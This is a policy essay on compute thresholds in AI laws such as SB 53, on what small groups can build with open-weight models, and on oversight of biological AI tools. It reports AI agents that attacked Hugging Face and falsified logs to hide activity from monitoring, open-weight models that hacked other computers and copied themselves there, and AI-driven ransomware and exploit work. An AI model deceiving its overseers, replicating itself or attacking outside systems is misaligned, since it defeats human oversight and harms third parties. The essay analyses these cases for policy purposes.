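OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He could have meant the amount of training compute or the severity of the harm. McCandlish says the incident fell outside the law because the law relies on the 10^26 compute threshold. The statute's wording better supports the interpretation that Snow meant severity.

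SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. An event qualifies if it fits at least one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
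- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The first and third descriptions require physical harm, and the accounts of the attack include none. The second depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires deaths or damage far beyond anything reported about the attack. The incident would therefore fall outside all three descriptions even if OpenAI had trained the models with 10^28 FLOP.

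The fourth is harder to rule out. Falsifying logs looks like an attempt to deceive the developer's monitoring, and a cybersecurity test isn't obviously an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. The state would still have to decide whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. I think one could reasonably argue that it did, because agents had coordinated an attack on an outside company and concealed some of their activity. If the state agreed, the outcome could depend on whether the models exceeded the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders can't readily check this, because large developers usually keep their training compute secret.

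The harm requirements were thus enough to exclude the incident under three of the four descriptions. Under the fourth, the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, the compute threshold, or both could have excluded it. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services gave some support to the explanation based on harm, telling Mission Local that SB 53 doesn't aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Late changes to the bill may also have mattered, because legislators folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to the California State Assembly.

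Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not by itself have guaranteed a report. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has asked for a different change, which would require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This wording describes the Hugging Face attack much better than the present definition does, but the change would leave the compute threshold in place, so the same attack by a model below 10^26 FLOP could still go unreported.

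### What these cases show about small groups

McCandlish's disclosure and the Hugging Face attack both concern companies with enormous resources. The disclosure shows that a 10^26 threshold can miss highly capable models, but not that a university lab or an independent collective can build an equivalent one.

A hypothetical frontier model that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would fall well below the state threshold. At the rental prices used earlier, renting the chips for the final run alone would cost about $42 million to $57 million. A small group that obtained $50 million would still need to know how to train a frontier model with so little compute.

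Anthropic also believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though McCandlish acknowledges that the company can't see their training data. If Anthropic is right, even some other large developers lack its methods, and there is little reason to expect that a small group already has them. The disclosure may be stronger evidence that Anthropic's researchers are far ahead than that catching up with them has become easy.

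backslashN draws a more worrying conclusion. Some proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring the world's largest computing clusters. They assume that a developer outside those clusters couldn't make dangerous use of the latest algorithms even if it knew them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. This is a serious objection to such proposals, but it still requires the algorithms to spread. They could spread through publications, staff moves or theft, or other developers could rediscover them. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much. It could also help a small group make discoveries that once needed a large staff, although so far that is a possibility and not something the disclosure demonstrates.

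A law can fail to cover a large developer's efficient model and a small group's modified model for different reasons. Lowering the threshold, or basing it on the company, would help cover the large developer's model but would do little about the small group's, because the group can start from weights that someone else has already paid to train.

### Is compute still a useful first filter?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, but should not rely on it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. On this view, if testing shows that a model above the threshold is harmless, its developer could face lighter duties.

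Compute works well as a regulatory threshold because developers can estimate it before training begins, which they cannot do with capability. A laboratory planning a 10^21 FLOP run can tell without hiring a lawyer that it is far below the threshold. A regulator can later compare the estimate with records of chip use. Testing a finished model properly, by contrast, takes expertise that many small groups lack.

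How accurate a threshold needs to be also depends on what the law does with the models it catches. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. A threshold could serve that purpose reasonably well if it covered most leading developers, even if it missed some of their models. It would work much less well as the only trigger for emergency powers or incident reports, because a missed model could be the one that causes the harm.

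Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher and early critic of fixed thresholds, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because smaller models often outperform older and much larger ones. She favoured thresholds that move as the field changes, together with broader measures of risk. Moving thresholds would be less likely to become outdated, but the regulator would need reliable information about how much compute developers use. If McCandlish is right that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute, public estimates may not be good enough.

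The disclosure also strengthens Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's criticism of training compute thresholds. They would instead regulate companies based on their research spending. According to backslashN, McCandlish's figures include later training, and most of the models still fall below 10^26 FLOP. A company-based test would cover Anthropic no matter how efficiently it trained Claude. Ziosi lists Ball as now working at OpenAI, which such a test would also cover.

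Adding capability tests to a compute threshold answers only part of this criticism. If a law requires testing only above 10^26 FLOP, the tests can show that some models above the threshold aren't dangerous, but they can't find dangerous models below it. Finding those would require another trigger for testing, such as a warning from an outside researcher, an incident, or a strong result on a relevant benchmark. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold allows for this.

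Large developers have also discussed measuring capability during training. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over FLOP because an algorithm that improves a model's predictions lowers the loss even if the developer uses no additional compute.

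But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. He regards loss as an excellent research tool with several drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is also a weak measure for small groups' models, because a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model to use hacking tools doesn't change the original model's pretraining loss, and a model trained only on protein sequences has no comparable loss on ordinary text.

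I think compute is worth keeping as a first filter for large training runs, mainly because the alternatives are harder to apply in advance. The evidence from 2026 gives much less support to laws that use compute as the only filter.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under regulation. McCandlish says the change could affect Anthropic more than most other developers because Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors, although Anthropic could also absorb the cost more easily than most because of its size.

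David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about 100 times below the compute used for leading models. He warned that the rules could reach smaller firms and independent developers, who would be less able to bear the costs than well-funded laboratories.

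His point about fixed costs is sound. Suppose complying with a law costs $1 million for each new model. That adds about 7% to the $14 million chip bill for a 10^25 FLOP run, but less than 1% to the $139 million bill for a run ten times as large. The added cost would be an even greater burden for a developer with little revenue.

Sacks's claim that 10^25 FLOP is far from the frontier looks weaker after McCandlish's disclosure four days later. If some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a model just above the proposed threshold could be within a factor of ten of them in compute. Sacks may still be right about the largest models, but his comparison doesn't show that every model near 10^25 FLOP is far less capable.

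Whether the proposal would burden start-ups depends mostly on how the bill defines a large developer, which neither man's reported remarks make clear. If it used a revenue test like California's, a start-up with revenue below $500 million would avoid the heavier duties no matter what it trained. Without a size test, the bill could cover any start-up able to spend roughly $14 million to $19 million on chips for one run. Some start-ups can, so Sacks's concern would then be reasonable. The EU already applies its 10^25 threshold regardless of revenue, and the experience of smaller companies there would be better evidence of the burden than either side's predictions.

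Hardly any independent developers could pay for a 10^25 FLOP training run, so the law would cover many of them only if it attributed the original model's compute to everyone who later fine-tuned it.

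## What have small groups shown they can build?

Small groups have made AI systems that carry out cyberattacks in tests, and one university-led team used about seven chip-hours of training to match a commercial reasoning model's score on a science exam. They did this by adapting models that large developers had trained and released. No small group has publicly shown that it can train a leading general-purpose model from scratch.

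### Smaller models and cheaper campaigns

Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Puri averaged each model's scores on the same six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science questions, following instructions and similar skills. The model size needed to average 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year.

The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, so 35% was a modest score. The web pages Puri cites date from May 2025 at the latest, which suggests the tenfold fall happened in 2024 and early 2025. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on these benchmarks without making them much more useful.

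The second half of the study estimates the computing power that four kinds of harmful campaign would need if models with fewer than 30 billion parameters produced the material. Each is based on a real case. One is the 2015 fraud in which the network-equipment company Ubiquiti lost more than $46 million to people who impersonated its employees by email. Another is a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. The other two involve fake nude images used for extortion and scam calls in a cloned voice. One older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer would be enough for most of the range of estimates. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the upper estimates.

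A rough calculation for the tweets supports this. The largest version Puri considered has 100,000 tweets of 100 tokens each, written by a model with 30 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them takes 2 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 25 minutes on the H100 chip from the earlier cost example. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, but even at a hundredth of that speed the job would take less than two days.

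A campaign could still fail even if the computation is cheap. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown models this small to be good enough, although the study cites an experiment in which open models with 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The email simulation assumes the attacker already has access to the company's accounts, and getting that access may be the hardest part. Fraud and disinformation are also much less severe than the mass-casualty harms in the frontier-AI laws, and the simulations don't test whether a small model could help cause those.

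To see whether a lower compute limit could stop the campaigns, Puri compared them with five ordinary uses of AI and reported that all five need more computation. That looks wrong for the smallest use, a day's transcription for a 20-person call centre. The study estimates that this takes at most 10^14 FLOP, thousands of times less than the tweets in the calculation above. But training a recommendation system takes at least 10^18 FLOP, so Puri's conclusion still holds that a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a great deal of legitimate business and research.

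### How far open-weight models trail

Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since Puri's data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they trail closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each one's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

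The lag differs somewhat on other measures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months. Since that length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

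The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This fits the concern that developers train for the public tests. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open-weight models keep up well on key benchmarks but are less reliable than the best closed models as agents in varied situations.

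| Source | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
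| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

These figures show how long a small group waits before it can download something close to a frontier model and modify it without supervision. Defenders have roughly that long to prepare, plus any time the large developer spent testing its model before release. The figures don't show what small groups can train, because Moonshot and Amazon aren't small groups.

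### Chips, at home and at university

Weights are only useful to a group that can run them. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape control, said that frontier-capable systems need at least eight to sixteen chips, and sometimes 72 or more. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill fourteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would cut that to seven chips, but would probably reduce the model's quality somewhat. Sixteen rented H100s cost about $32 to $44 an hour at the prices used earlier, which a small group could afford for days or weeks.

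Smaller models can run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

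A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that models on hardware costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart". That is one person's experience, but it's compatible with Epoch AI's results, since a model can do well in a science exam and still fail at a long practical task. The engineer also pointed out that memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which could push more users towards large cloud providers.

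University researchers have a little more hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found that most could use one to eight chips at a time, for days or at most weeks. Eight H100s running for 30 days at the speed assumed earlier would perform about 8.3 × 10^21 FLOP, one twelve-thousandth of the compute threshold in the state laws. Most of the researchers surveyed had older or weaker chips than H100s.

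Groups other than the best-known companies can train large models by pooling resources or raising money. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Arcee AI, a start-up, began releasing a 400-billion-parameter model in January 2026. Both groups had more resources than a typical university lab.

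A lab without such backing can still do a lot by fine-tuning. In January 2025 a team from Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and the start-up Contextual AI released s1-32B. They fine-tuned an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked examples generated with a Google model. The final training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost less than $20 to rent. In Epoch AI's data, s1-32B scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 60% for OpenAI's o1-mini, released four and a half months earlier. Alibaba's original model scored 47%.

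As with Alpaca, the low price excludes most of the development cost. Answering science exam questions isn't a dangerous capability, but the same approach could bring out a skill the original developer never tested for, at a cost too low to draw a grant committee's attention.

### The falling price of using AI

The cost of running models is falling even faster than the size Puri measured. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

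Prices fall fastest just after a score first becomes possible, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year. A project that costs $10,000 in model use today would cost about $59 in two years at the 13-fold rate and $400 at the fivefold rate.

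Falling prices for running AI models help small groups most when they need many attempts at a hard problem, because an agent system that was too expensive to run last year may be affordable now. Lower prices for running models don't make training a frontier model cheaper. Some of the cheapest models are closed, so the companies selling access can still monitor their use. A reader of the article suggested that investors may be subsidising today's prices, in which case the underlying cost has fallen less than prices have.

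### Three experiments with cyberattacks

Six people at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built a research prototype of ransomware powered by AI, which they describe in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. While testing the prototype, they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. The security company ESET found it there and announced in August 2025 that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware.

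The NYU team used open-weight models that OpenAI had released only three weeks before ESET's announcement. The smaller model can run on a gaming chip. In laboratory tests, the team's system carried out an entire attack without human direction, and one full run cost about 70 cents at commercial prices. The researchers said the prototype wouldn't work outside the laboratory, so ESET was wrong about the threat, though it had correctly identified what the software was designed to do.

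A six-person team at Epoch AI produced a more serious result in October 2026. Their report, summarised in Epoch AI's listing, covers the period between the publication of a security fix for the Firefox browser and its arrival on users' machines. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox is widely used software rather than a laboratory target. Outsiders learned of the result because Epoch AI chose to publish it.

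*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that, in tests, several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models broke into another computer and set up a working copy of themselves there. The largest needed two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour, while two smaller ones each ran on a single older chip for $1 to $2 an hour and would fit on a gaming chip. The targets were simple, and frontier models succeeded much more often. The paper notes that this kind of spread is easier for the weaker models because a frontier model would need far more hardware to run its copies.

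These experiments are good evidence that a small team can assemble a worrying system within months of a suitable model's release. They don't show that small teams reach new capabilities before large developers do, since OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba trained the models, and closed models were months ahead of the open-weight ones in cybersecurity. We also can't estimate from them how often small teams build such systems, because all three experiments came from researchers who wanted to publish. A team that kept its results private, or didn't recognise what it had built, would leave no published record. ESET found the NYU prototype only because the team had put it on a public website.

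### Could a small group be first?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks that a small team could overtake everyone else. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he notes that the human brain learns to do science and run companies without a data centre, and infers that a fairly simple, very efficient learning algorithm exists but hasn't been discovered. In his view, large language models don't use this algorithm, and he expects them to stall before they match people in every area. He guesses that once someone gets the right algorithm to do anything impressive, it would take at most 30 more person-years of research to build a system far better than people at almost everything. On that estimate, ten people could do it in three years, with modest hardware and perhaps without anyone noticing.

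The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that the algorithm is simple enough for ten people to find, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine it. The expected stall in language models hasn't arrived. In Mozilla's figures, the best closed models complete tasks of around 12 hours half the time, and that length is still doubling every few months. But Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on a stall, because somebody could find a much more efficient alternative even if language models keep improving.

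However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, finds that the most important past algorithms helped large training runs far more than small ones. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those training small models gained efficiency at a rate closer to that of hardware improvement. If new algorithms follow the same pattern, a small group that discovers one will gain much less from it than a large company.

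*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difference with two simple equations. In both, C is capability, A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute:

Usual assumption: C = A × T

Extreme dependence on scale: C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a small group has T = 10, a large developer has T = 1,000, and a discovery raises A from 10 to 1,000. Under the usual assumption, both become 100 times more capable. Under the second equation, the large developer still improves by a factor of 100, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, but the small group stays at 100 because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithm. Real algorithms presumably fall between these two cases.

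The same paper accepts Gundlach's finding but offers another explanation for it. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers were paying for large scale. A field short of compute might have looked for, and found, algorithms that work well on a few chips. If so, the historical pattern reflects the industry's priorities more than the limits of what is possible.

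In 2017, Google's researchers trained the larger of their original transformer models on eight chips in three and a half days, a run that a university group could have afforded. A small group could therefore have developed the transformer, but the large gains came later, when companies trained much bigger ones.

Byrnes's scenario requires an algorithm that, unlike any major one so far, provides most of its benefit at small scale. Gundlach's evidence makes this less likely. It doesn't rule it out, because almost all of the evidence comes from the kind of system Byrnes expects the new algorithm to replace. A small group is still much more likely to be first to develop a narrow skill than broad superhuman ability.

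### Do small budgets catch up?

Gundlach's earlier study, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predicts that small budgets eventually catch up. The argument rests on a formula for a language model's error:

error = E + a × C^(−α)

Here C is effective compute, E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and a and α are constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero for everyone, so the difference in error between any two developers also shrinks towards zero.

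In an invented example, a small group and a leader start out equal, with a removable error of 1 and α = 0.1. Each year, better hardware and algorithms quadruple the effective compute each can buy for the same money. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14.4-fold a year.

| Years from start | Small group's removable error | Leader's removable error | Gap |
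|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The gap peaks after about five years and then closes. But the leader's removable error falls from nearly nine-tenths of the small group's in the first year to about one-seventh in the fifteenth. Whether the small group has caught up therefore depends on the task. A small difference in error hardly matters for drafting letters, but it could matter a lot for a long chain of steps where one mistake ruins the result.

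The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally, which Gundlach's later study disputes. If the small group's effective compute only doubles each year while the leader's still grows 14.4-fold, the gap peaks at 0.46 after about seven years and is still 0.34 after fifteen. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which would reduce it a thousandfold in just under four years. But that estimate comes from frontier models, and small groups may not see the same rate.

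A briefing on *Meek Models* from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (January 2026) adds that extra inference compute also brings diminishing returns, and suggests that governments will need to do more than restrict access to powerful hardware. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the paper, says in a presentation of Gundlach and colleagues' work that if only big models have advanced abilities, a few companies or countries will dominate, and preventing the theft of their models will be crucial. If small models have these abilities too, he says, poorer countries will get better tools, and so will cybercriminals.

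## Do specialised biological models escape oversight?

Universities and start-ups can already afford to build biological AI models, and the frontier-AI laws in the United States and Europe cover almost none of them. The largest published models used about a fiftieth of the training compute that the three state laws set as their threshold. Even a much larger model might not be covered, because a model trained only on DNA doesn't clearly fit California's or the EU's definition of a general model.

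### What protein and genome models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. A genome is a string in the four letters of DNA. A model can learn from these strings much as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting missing or upcoming letters in millions of examples. Evolution has eliminated most sequences that don't work, so a model that predicts well has learned something about which sequences do. Researchers use such models to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, or whether a virus is likely to resist a drug.

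Other models predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, as AlphaFold does, or propose new sequences with a chosen function, such as binding to a drug target. Most of the worry about new pathogens concerns the models that propose sequences, but most genome language models still only score or summarise the sequences they receive, according to CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service. Of 88 documents on genetic design, ten described models that produce new sequences.

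These models need far less computation than a chatbot, which has to be trained on law, cookery, computer code and many other subjects. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that three MIT graduate students built Boltz-1 in four months and matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Even $50,000 is far more than the $139 calculated earlier for 10^20 FLOP, but that calculation probably describes the first AlphaFold, a much smaller system from 2018.

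Training is cheap partly because other people paid for the data. AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that a small group can download for free. The archive took decades of laboratory work and, by an estimate Righetti and colleagues cite, cost about $12 billion. But renting more chips can't make up for missing data where nobody has measured a trait, such as what makes one variant of a virus spread faster than another.

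Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities built the vast majority. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, for example because other researchers cited them heavily. About one model in five is a fine-tuned version of an existing one.

### Training compute and the legal lines

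The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the evidence, mentions this lower threshold as one of several early government responses to the risk. None of the three state laws has an equivalent threshold for biological models.

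The table compares four leading models with the old biological threshold. The ESM3 figure comes from its developer, and the others are estimates based on published parameter counts and training data sizes. For Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, the formula used earlier gives 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Main developer | Training compute | Above 10^23? | Chip rental at $2 an hour |
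|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, largest version | Meta | About 7 × 10^22 FLOP | No | $0.1 million |
| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | $0.8 million |
| ESM3, largest version | EvolutionaryScale | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | $1.5 million |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | $3.1 million |

All four fall below both the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk and the states' 10^26 threshold. Their actual costs were probably higher than the rental figures. Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs in the high millions of dollars, and unusual model designs often use chips less efficiently than the calculation assumes. At the low end, some models in Epoch AI's database took only 10^17 FLOP.

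Righetti and colleagues cite two- to fourfold annual growth in the compute used to train leading biological models. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2 would reach 10^26 FLOP in roughly three to six years. It could take longer, since Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), found that growth had slowed after 2021.

Restoring the 10^23 line would cover some of the largest models, but these probably aren't the ones that most need attention. ESM3 and Evo 2 are among the few biological models whose developers tested for biological risks before release. ESM-2, which falls just below the line, is the model that others most often build on, with 58 descendants in Epoch AI's database. The order also applied to companies, so a nonprofit such as the Arc Institute might have argued that it didn't have to report.

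A biological model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that in several classes of biological model, larger models don't consistently outperform smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data limits progress more than a lack of compute does, perhaps even more so for capabilities that could be misused. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already warned that reporting rules written for chatbots might do little about biological tools.

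### A reversed drug model and sixteen new viruses

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, described an experiment with their software, which normally proposes new medicines and avoids molecules it predicts will be poisonous. When they reversed that preference, it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, including some known chemical-warfare agents. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* still used the result to illustrate the danger in September 2026.

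The team made none of the 40,000 molecules and left some details out of its publication, so nobody knows how many a chemist could produce or how many are as poisonous as the software predicted. But the company had built an ordinary commercial tool, and no AI law required it to tell anyone what the tool could do, so any protection came from the researchers' own judgement.

The best-known biological demonstration went further because the team built and tested its designs. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute led the work, which the team first posted in September 2025 and published in *Science* in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in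 the lab* (2026), the team assembled 285 designs, and 16 of them produced viruses that reproduced and killed *E. coli*. Some killed the bacteria more effectively than the natural virus used as a template, and a mixture worked on strains that had become resistant to that natural virus.

The team chose viruses that can't infect people, animals or plants. Evo 2's developers had also trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The template, ΦX174, is one of the smallest and best-studied viruses, so success with it doesn't show that a model could design a much larger one. About 94% of the assembled designs failed, and the researchers had to grow the designs to find out which ones worked.

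Reactions differed over how to weigh the potential medical benefits against the risk of misuse. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* that the technique could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University responded in *Science* by calling for compulsory screening of DNA orders.

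### How many tools are risky, and how many have safeguards

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of AI-enabled biological tools in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and viral vector design, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They picked 57 that appeared to be at the frontier and scored each on the capabilities someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was. They combined these scores to place each tool in one of three groups.

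RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools red, meaning that it recommended action, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the red tools can perform functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. More than 60% of the red tools, or at least eight, are open source and so cannot be recalled.

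The 23% red share applies to tools the researchers had picked out as advanced, and the share among all 1,131 is probably much lower. A red score is a reason to test a tool more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone could cause harm with it. RAND is now building an observatory to replace the one-off index. It will track tools continuously and include a calculator that lets developers assess their own. A small group could use the calculator without hiring a specialist but doesn't have to, and RAND says the result won't serve as a safety certificate.

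Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database have any documented safeguard, and 2.5% have a documented risk assessment from before release. The database includes general chatbots from large developers, 95% of which have safeguards, while only 1.4% of the other models do, or fewer than 20. Villalobos and Atanasov found a share below 3% in an earlier set of more than 360 models, but they concentrated on the most advanced ones, so the two counts don't show a trend.

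Language models extracted most of the information in the 2026 database. People checked every entry that reported a safeguard, so they would have caught safeguards recorded in error but not ones the language models had missed. More importantly, many of the biological models in it don't need safeguards. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, distinguishes tools that help design or engineer biology from the many that only classify or interpret data. Neither of Epoch AI's counts gives the share of hazardous models that have safeguards, which would be a fair measure.

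Even so, the fact that some tools are harmless doesn't fully explain why specialised models get so much less oversight than chatbots. More than 100 researchers have endorsed testing biological models before release, according to Righetti and colleagues, yet few developers do it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes a similar complaint from scientists at six universities, who say that other life sciences wouldn't tolerate this lack of testing.

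### Is laboratory work still the bottleneck?

To turn a dangerous sequence into a working pathogen, somebody has to obtain the materials, make the organism, keep it alive and test whether it behaves as predicted. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concludes that the studies available by late 2024 were often speculative or weak in method, and that the chatbots and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Many sceptics emphasise tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from written instructions.

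The largest controlled trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave the sceptics some support. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best chatbots then available, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

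| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

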